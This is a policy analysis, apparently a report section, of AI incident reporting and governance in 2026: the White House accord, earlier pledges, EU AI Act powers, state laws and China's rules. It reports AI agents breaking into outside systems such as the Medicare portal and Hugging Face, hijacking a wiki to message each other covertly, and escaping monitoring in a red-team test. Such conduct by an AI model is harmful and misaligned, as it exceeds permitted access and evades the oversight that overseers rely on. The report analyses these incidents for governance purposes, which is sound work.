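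Andersson Sundén and colleagues identify a problem with comparing AI to chemicals. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Incident reviewers would largely avoid that judgement because they start with a known event and look for its cause, whereas weapons inspectors may have to show that nothing forbidden has happened anywhere on a site. Reviewers would still face a difficulty like that of biological inspections if they had to establish that a firm's logs were complete.

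Several proposals borrow the chemical convention's control of ingredients. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports an analogy between chemical precursors and AI chips, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests chip monitoring, data centre audits and challenge inspections. These measures could help enforce a limit on training large models but would be much less useful after an intrusion, because records of chip use do not show why an agent ignored a website's access controls.

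How to protect secrets is a more useful lesson for incident review. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) warns that states will refuse monitoring that reveals too much about their industries or state secrets. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a narrow check for data centres, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips and learns whether each chip is in use but not what it is computing. Under a proposal published by War on the Rocks, a jointly run secretariat would receive limited records and request managed access only when the evidence suggested a breach.

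In the Medicare case, reviewers could have started by asking whether OpenAI's agent took credentials. They could have searched the relevant logs on the company's own computers, with unrelated customer data and training details hidden. If the logs had not explained the agent's behaviour, they could have asked OpenAI to rerun the model on its own hardware while they watched, without copying the weights. OpenAI could have withheld a file, but it would have had to offer another way to answer the question. The trial visit in biology suggests that reviewers might still have distrusted what they could not see, so the rules would need to specify who decides whether the alternative is good enough.

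A trade penalty would be hard to apply to the United States, the country that matters most. Belfield suggests letting only states with internationally certified rules for frontier AI import advanced chips. That would put pressure on countries that need foreign chips, but less on the United States, whose companies design most of the leading ones. The closest equivalent to the chemical trade ban would be for a group of large markets to restrict models from states outside the treaty. American firms might then lobby Washington to join, as chemical firms did, or to retaliate.

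*The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that leading AI development brings prestige, so restraint looks like weakness. That argument applies more to capability limits than to incident review, which does not require a firm to fall behind. After the intrusions of 2026, a developer might benefit from an outside finding that it had fixed a fault. But firms could share PhRMA's fear that the public would see an inspection as evidence of guilt. Routine reviews of minor incidents at every large developer would make any one review less damaging.

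A review body would also struggle to hire people. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with perhaps $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier developers. The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years' service, so it keeps losing expertise. A review body could fill the gap by borrowing engineers from developers, but other developers would worry about leaks.

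Military use may be the hardest obstacle. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* expects military AI to be even harder to verify than biology, because software is intangible and changes quickly. Governments would probably insist on excluding military systems, as they do in other fields, but the armed forces can use the same model as commercial customers. A workable exclusion would have to cover only particular military uses and leave the model open to review when it caused an incident elsewhere.

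AI firms and governments could copy the chemical trial inspections without waiting for a treaty. They could take an incident that is already public, give a small international team managed access to the records, and see which questions the team could answer and what secrets it learned. The Medicare intrusion would be a good choice if OpenAI has kept the logs.

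## The White House accord and earlier voluntary pledges by AI firms

On 29 September 2026, six days after the Security Council meeting, President Trump and the heads of six American AI companies signed a one-page safety accord. The companies agreed that outside auditors should check their safeguards, but the accord gave no government, American or foreign, the right to be told about an incident or see the evidence. AI firms had made similar pledges in 2023 and 2024 and kept them unevenly.

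### What the six companies signed

The document's title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump signed as well. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, under which each company should have four layers of controls:

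1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment, and that stop them hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways"
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure problems are fixed
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors

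The first layer responds to the summer's intrusions. It covers training, so it would apply to the experimental model that entered the Australian Medicare portal. Better monitoring could also have revealed that intrusion sooner. If the companies carry out the accord, it could therefore achieve something that a review treaty would not, since a review takes place after the event.

The wording leaves the companies a good deal of room, since they "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers. A former official who negotiated binding security agreements with foreign investors objects in *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security News Wire) that nobody can test either word, and found "will" only in a promise to meet regularly about standards. This is slightly unfair, because the accord ends with a statement that the companies "are committed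 to doing this". But the audit has no stated scope, so it would be hard to show that a firm had broken its commitment to one.

NDTV Profit (2026) pointed out that the accord contains no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. The auditor's findings go to the company's own board, and the firm has no duty to pass them to a regulator or to a country its model has harmed. The auditor assesses whether the controls work in general, and nobody is assigned to investigate individual incidents, such as why a particular agent broke into a server.

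There were no deadlines in September, but the companies and administration officials agreed on some dates at a meeting on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each firm is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The announced dates don't cover how quickly a firm must report an incident.

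### A substitute for a regulator?

Zuckerberg was the accord's main author. Gold (2026) first reported, in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, that the idea came from a conversation with the House speaker, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for China's president the week before. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Huang helped win support for it. Stan (2026) reports, in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the text, but neither company signed.

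The administration had spent the summer considering a national AI regulator. One option resembled FINRA, the broker-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers. The other resembled the film industry's voluntary age ratings. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, saw a pattern of proposals for binding review becoming voluntary after industry contact. But the two options differ more than the term "industry-run" suggests, because FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the business, while a studio can release a film without a rating.

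Zuckerberg objected to the FINRA option in a phone call with Trump in August. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) reports that Trump placed the call, and that Zuckerberg did not ask him to drop the plan but wanted appointees who shared the president's light-touch approach. In an essay that month, Zuckerberg argued that delaying a model's release by even a month would seriously endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, compared a state regulator to the department that issues driving licences, with models queuing for a test (Exame's *Ligação de Zuckerberg à Casa Branca reabre disputa* (2026)).

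The companies may have offered the accord to avoid the regulator. The sequence of events fits, and Zuckerberg had that motive, but not all of the other signatories shared it. Trump had not ruled out a new body. He was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but had not said who would sit on it or how it would work, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

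AI Central, a newsletter critical of the large developers, wrote that the signatories had spent September demanding binding federal oversight and then signed something weaker than any of them had asked for. This is right about Anthropic, because Amodei had called for slower development and for outside evaluators working inside the companies with complete access. An auditor hired by the company may get much less. The claim is mostly right about OpenAI, which had dropped its opposition to safety bills in California. In June, OpenAI had also published a blueprint for a federal framework that would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

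Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had been arguing against strict government oversight only weeks before the accord. Because the accord needed all six signatures, it could not go much further than the most reluctant signatory would accept. Zuckerberg more or less acknowledged this when he called it an accord "that the whole industry could come to".

### The argument for starting with a pledge

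The companies and the White House produced the accord in about a week. By comparison, American chemical plants received their first routine international inspections about three years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. In *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, several supporters of the earlier pledges called voluntary commitments a good first step because they are faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see how a policy works in practice before making it law.

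Getting rivals to accept the same list also has some value. Zuckerberg wrote that the accord should give people more confidence in what each lab is building (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)). Customers and journalists can now ask each of the six firms who its auditor is, and a firm with no answer will look bad next to its competitors.

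Outside auditing may be the accord's most important gain. Developers do much of their own safety testing, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that with an outside evaluator they would no longer be the only judges of whether their safeguards work. Trump's officials had been suspicious of the groups best suited to this work because many have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, treats the president's signature as a change of position. The signature makes it harder for officials to reject outside evaluation in principle, though they could still object to a particular evaluator.

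Supporters can also cite a line in the text saying that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps". The signatories and the administration disagree about how strong a commitment that line is. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, treated the matter as finished.

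### Too little, or a burden on smaller rivals?

AI Central claims that every frontier developer already has safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so the accord changes nothing. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, also thought the accord went little further than existing pledges. The December meeting raises some doubt about this, because companies that already had the kind of internal team and external auditor described would not need until the end of the year to arrange them. Perhaps Anthropic and OpenAI already had both, while Nvidia still had real work to do.

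AI Central also accuses the six firms of writing the rules for their competitors. If Congress later turned the four layers into law, the signatories would already comply, while smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights would have to build all four from scratch. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, has likewise described the large labs' safety campaign as a way to shut out rivals.

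These two criticisms are hard to reconcile, because an accord that requires almost nothing cannot burden anyone much. The second becomes serious only if a law copies the accord and adds penalties. The burden would then be heaviest for small firms, because much of the cost is fixed. A $2 million annual audit, for example, would take 10% of the revenue of a firm earning $20 million and 0.01% of the revenue of a firm earning $20 billion. Exempting firms below a certain size would solve most of this problem, so the criticism is a better argument for careful drafting than for having no law.

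In August, smaller firms complained that the government was keeping its rules for testing frontier models private, after a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies (Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Developers that did not attend cannot easily prepare for the rules without seeing them.

### How firms kept the promises of 2023 and 2024

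In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies, and nine more firms joined over the following year. Of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord, only xAI had not made the earlier pledges. The companies promised to have internal and external testers examine their models before release, protect the models' weights from theft, make it easier for others to report flaws, and publish what their models could and could not do. They also promised to share safety findings. Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to share such findings, according to GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*.

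In 2025 researchers scored all 16 companies against a rubric built from the eight commitments, counting only behaviour that the companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was 54%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 firms scored zero. The other five must therefore have averaged about 54% in that area, so their disclosures also left a lot out.

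A low score could mean that a firm had poor security, or that it had good security but did not disclose it. Firms have sensible reasons to withhold details that could help attackers. Neither the researchers nor anyone else outside the companies could tell which was true from public information, but an outside reviewer with confidential access could.

The intrusions of 2026 happened despite OpenAI's top score in the study. The score could still be accurate, because a company could keep most of the 2023 pledges and still have such an accident. The pledges focused on testing models before release and did not cover an agent that broke into a government server while still in training.

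Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made further pledges at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025 setting out how they would assess severe risks and at what threshold they would act. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. xAI produced only a draft by the summit and then missed its own deadline for a final version.

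It is easier to check whether a company has published a framework than whether it follows one. In one discouraging example from 2026, The New York Times reported on the day of the White House lunch that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The second layer of the accord requires companies to "empower" an internal team, but that term leaves unclear what happens when executives disagree with the team.

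| Pledge | Information the firms share | Outside access | If a firm fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Models' abilities and limits; safety findings | Outside testers before release | No penalty |
| Seoul, 2024 | Safety frameworks and risk thresholds | Left largely to each firm | Promise to halt a model that is too risky, with no penalty |
| White House, 2026 | Audit reports to the firm's own board | An auditor, with no rule on who chooses it | Board committee to ensure a fix, with no penalty |

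The pledges carry some legal risk. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might pursue a firm that advertised an independent audit and never had one. This power does not let it punish a firm for making no statement about safety.

### Why a firm might prefer a pledge, and why some want more

A company that signs a pledge keeps most of the control that a binding review would take away. It can choose the evaluator, limit what the evaluator sees, decide when to publish and change its commitments if they prove unworkable. Changing them can be reasonable, since a test that made sense for a chatbot may be useless for an agent two years later. A pledge is also less likely than a binding review to delay a release, and delay was Zuckerberg's main concern.

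The weakness of voluntary pledges is that a careful firm can fall behind a less careful one. Suppose two developers are equally advanced and a thorough outside assessment takes two months. If only one does the assessment, the other gains a two-month lead, and the first firm's investors will press it to skip the next one. A legal duty on both would remove the advantage of skipping. This is presumably part of why Amodei, who says he wants to slow down, asks for rules rather than relying on Anthropic's own restraint.

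An American law would cover Microsoft and Amazon, which stayed outside the accord, but not Chinese developers, so Zuckerberg's objection about the lead over China would also apply to the law. The objection applies less to incident review, which need not delay a release.

### The antitrust suit

Firms that try to solve this problem by agreeing with each other risk breaking competition law. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business, which signed the accord as xAI). The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

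Separate public statements do not normally count as an agreement, so the subscribers would have to show that the companies had coordinated. Eleven days after the subscribers sued, all four firms signed a joint document and promised to meet regularly. The document covers safety controls and does not mention slowing development, so it probably carries fairly little antitrust risk. Trump's signature helps protect it politically, but a president cannot exempt companies from antitrust law by signing a pledge with them.

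In 2023 GovAI suggested that the White House's endorsement of information sharing might ease earlier worries about antitrust law, but in 2026 Amodei was still asking for a waiver. In November 2026 most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law requiring each firm to undergo review would avoid much of the difficulty, because the firms would not need to agree on anything among themselves.

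### Shared limits on capability

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed a much more ambitious agreement. Under it, AI labs would set limits on how far their systems could exceed human ability and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

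They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The suggestion came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten every time, its perplexity is 10. A better model that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. In general, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. The metric is appealing because a lab can reduce a complicated model to a single number and compare it with a rival's.

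Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. Kaplan also argued that limiting it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks. This training can make an agent far more effective without improving its ability to predict text, so a limit on perplexity would not restrict it.

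Kaplan's objection is strong, and the intrusions of 2026 support it. The agents did damage by acting persistently through software tools, and a perplexity score would reveal little about that. The exchange still achieved more than most voluntary efforts do. Within a week, one company had made a proposal and its closest rival had published real figures in response. But rivals would have to take each other's figures on trust. A lab that doubted a competitor's number would want to see the model measured, so an agreement on limits would eventually raise the same question of outside access as incident review.

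### Disclosure and evaluation by invitation

Voluntary arrangements have produced much of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had entered outside systems, and Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents during testing. Infosecurity Magazine linked the accord's wording on hacking to these disclosures. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in the month it happened, but took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare one. Hugging Face already knew it was under attack, while Services Australia had noticed nothing, so firms may well disclose fastest when the victim would find out anyway.

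Evaluators invited in by AI firms have also had more access than any foreign government has secured by right. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spend three weeks testing its system for monitoring its own agents. They had deep access and found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. METR published the results in October in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of its most advanced models.

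This was a better result than many compulsory inspections achieve. Within a few months, the evaluators found a serious gap, the public learned of it and the company changed its practice. OpenAI had reasons to cooperate, since its agents' intrusions had made it the most criticised developer in the industry. A company with a cleaner reputation, or more to hide, could choose not to invite evaluators.

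According to AI Central, METR has also audited several of the agent incidents. These audits are close to incident review but lack legal force. Australia had no power to send METR into OpenAI after the Medicare intrusion or to decide which questions it should ask. At the end of September, the FTC disclosed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the incidents, and it planned to compel testimony from METR as well. Compelled testimony gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep evaluators out, because what the evaluators learn may later reach an enforcement agency.

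## Legal duties to report AI incidents and how firms have responded

The European Union already does part of what an international review body would do. Its AI Act, a 2024 law covering all 27 member states, gives the European Commission powers over foreign developers, including the American firms behind the intrusions of 2026. Several American states and China also require firms to report incidents, but only to their own authorities.

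### What the EU requires firms to report

The AI Act places extra duties on firms whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. These firms must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". The Act doesn't say how many days that allows. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which firms can sign to show that they comply, sets a deadline for each type of incident:

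- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The reporting period starts when the firm knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved, so it can't postpone its report by continuing to investigate. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the firm's response. The firm then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed.

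Signatories also keep the information they gather for at least five years. This is much better than deleting logs after 30 days, but it helps only once the firm has noticed an incident.

The Commission published a reporting form on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*). It also said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). That may reassure a firm's lawyers a little, but it does not grant immunity, because the Commission can still investigate what a report reveals.

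### What the Commission can inspect

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can demand information and documents, get access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. In the most serious cases, it can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market.

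Under *Article 92*, the European Commission can open an evaluation when the documents a firm has supplied are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* added detailed rules in July 2026. It allows access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and this access can match or exceed that of the firm's own employees. The Commission can tell the firm to switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators were looking at. It can also appoint outside experts. A firm may object that an expert lacks independence, but it has no veto, so it cannot stall a review in the way the United States stalled the WTO's appeal court.

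These rules also give firms some protection. Experts must keep business secrets confidential and follow security protocols, and the Commission must consider an expert's contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. A firm facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a fine can reach 3% of a firm's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a firm that gives misleading information or refuses access to its model. Christoph (2026) calculated in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

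The Commission's powers are only partly suited to reviewing incidents. It can evaluate a model's risks and the firm's compliance, but the articles on evaluation and fines do not require a firm to preserve the logs of a particular run. The AI Office could request those logs as documents only if they still existed.

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus package. The Commission had proposed delaying the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, to as late as December 2027. The package did not delay the powers over general-purpose models, and the consolidated text of 27 July marks no changes to the articles on evaluation and fines. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

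### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The intrusions of 2026 happened during training and testing, and the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers argue that this exemption puts the incidents outside the AI Office's jurisdiction (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model that it never released.

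A Commission official read the Act more broadly. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). People who spoke to Bloomberg said it could also be argued that the incidents were failures of risk assessment.

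The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which helps the Commission's case somewhat. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an agent that escaped by accident does not fit that definition well. No court has ruled on whether the exemption covers such an escape, and a firm facing a fine of several hundred million euros would have a strong reason to go to court over it.

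In another 2026 case, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, wrote roughly 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers found them. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and filed a report with the Commission, but the Commission would not disclose when it had received the report (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). Without that date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". It is also unclear which of the code's deadlines applied, if any, because the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm.

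### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Firms with systemic-risk models received extra questions. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both firms formal requests.

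On 6 November the Commission asked the firms for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that the firms had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, despite having a mandatory reporting rule and the power to fine, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

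In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. The Commission has not announced a fine or a compulsory evaluation.

Its unit overseeing the most advanced models is also small, according to Christoph, who cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the unit grow to at least 160 people by 2030.

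European enforcement against American firms also risks retaliation from the United States. After Brussels fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reported. Such tariffs would penalise European exporters, and a market smaller than the EU would find them harder to bear.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law on AI incident reporting. It requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or injury. The report gives the date and nature of the incident. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the state can share the report with the legislature, the governor and the federal government.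 The law does not set up a way to share it with foreign governments.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires faster reporting. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a report includes the date, a short plain statement, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model.

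The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline. California and New York cover theft of model weights or loss of control only if someone is hurt or killed. They also cover harm from a "catastrophic risk", which California defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Even if no harm results, they cover a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside an evaluation, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely (Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). A break-in that injures nobody normally falls outside all four categories.

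Unlike the EU's law, neither California's nor New York's expressly allows its state office to examine a developer's model after an incident. California does receive summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. These summaries could reveal problems with models still being tested, but the developers write them. State prosecutors can sue over violations, and a lawsuit could force a firm to disclose documents. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, a very small sum for a large developer.

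Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might well discover that a firm had failed to report an incident, but an annual audit could come months after the evidence had gone.

### The federal task force

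In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing and ruled out any mandatory approval of models. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through a public form. The department had processed none of them. The next day the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that all AI companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models.

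The task force called incident reporting a national security obligation, but its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The government would struggle to fine a firm for not reporting without a law that requires it. But it can pressure companies in other ways, as it did in June when it used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline.

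The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period ending on 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches and hacks. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 12 November Michael described progress on national reporting standards, and members discussed how banks, energy firms and other critical services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences (Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December, and its expiry could make firms more cautious about telling each other what had gone wrong.

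Foreign governments have no role in this system as described so far. Washington might pass on a warning, but an affected country would have no right to one. The administration has accepted a domestic duty for firms to report incidents while rejecting an international one, so it evidently objects to who would receive the reports and make the rules rather than to mandatory reporting itself.

### China's rules

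China has the shortest deadlines. The *Administrative Measures for National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*, in force since 1 November 2025, apply to companies that run networks or provide online services in the country. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a sufficiently serious incident to the police and the agency responsible for their sector. Most other companies have four hours to tell the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. They must send a fuller account within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

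China's Cybersecurity Law also lets authorities inspect network operators. In some respects, a Chinese developer therefore faces a stricter duty than an American one. But the rules concern damage to networks and data, and have no separate category for an AI model that behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. If a Chinese developer's AI agent broke into a foreign server from the developer's network without damaging that network, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report. Any report would go to the Chinese government, with no duty to tell the victim's government.

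### Signing, half-signing and refusing the EU code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice, though Google warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting deadlines, and complained that other parts would harm innovation.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta must still report serious incidents without undue delay under the Act, but it has not committed to a fixed number of days. It can expect more questions from the Commission, while signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

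A firm's signature does not show how it will respond to a specific request from the Commission. The EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which has advanced hacking abilities, before the company agreed in June 2026. During that time, Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, while OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model (IAPP). Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier noted that the AI Office would be able to insist on access from August. The prospect of that power may have contributed to Anthropic's decision, though the company's reasons are not public.

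### Lobbying, money and changes of position

American firms have often argued that the federal government should set the rules instead of the states. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor to treat a developer as complying with state law if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 the next month, saying it preferred a federal standard but AI was advancing too quickly to wait for one.

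New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and after pressure from the technology industry, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling it back (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, accepted much of California's wording but kept several of the original provisions (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*), and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents remained in the law.

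The industry also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a political group launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, supports a single national framework. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. When Bores ran for Congress, the group made him its first target and argued that laws like his would damage American competitiveness. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The developers therefore do not form a single lobby, though most say they want federal rules.

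AI firms' complaint about a patchwork of state laws is reasonable in principle, since 50 different reporting forms would take engineers' time away from fixing the fault. So far the complaint is weak for incident reporting, because New York copied much of California's law and the two laws differ mainly in their deadlines. According to Davis Polk, New York's new office can also accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own. Congress could create one reporting system without abolishing the states' other safety laws.

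OpenAI has changed its position the most. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California safety bill, and argued that the federal government should regulate the risks of frontier models. In June 2026 it published a blueprint calling for binding national rules, mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release, independent audits and whistleblower protection (The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*). It still preferred federal law but now wanted that law to be much stricter than the administration did. OpenAI released the blueprint before the public learned of the Hugging Face attack in July, so the outcry over that summer's intrusions cannot explain the shift.

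The Decoder suggests that OpenAI proposed compulsory testing for both safety and business reasons, since such testing would favour large companies and might keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market. The law would bind OpenAI whatever its motives. But the proposals gave the testing to an American agency, and supporting them does not commit OpenAI to letting a foreign or international reviewer see its logs.

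### Applying the deadlines to the Medicare intrusion

OpenAI had an internal record of the Medicare intrusion by 12 August 2026 and emailed Australia on 10 September, 29 days later. If the three main deadlines ran from 12 August, the company would have missed all of them.

| Time limit | Last day to report | How late the email was |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York) | 15 August | 26 days |
| 5 days (EU code, cybersecurity breaches) | 17 August | 24 days |
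| 15 days (California) | 27 August | 14 days |

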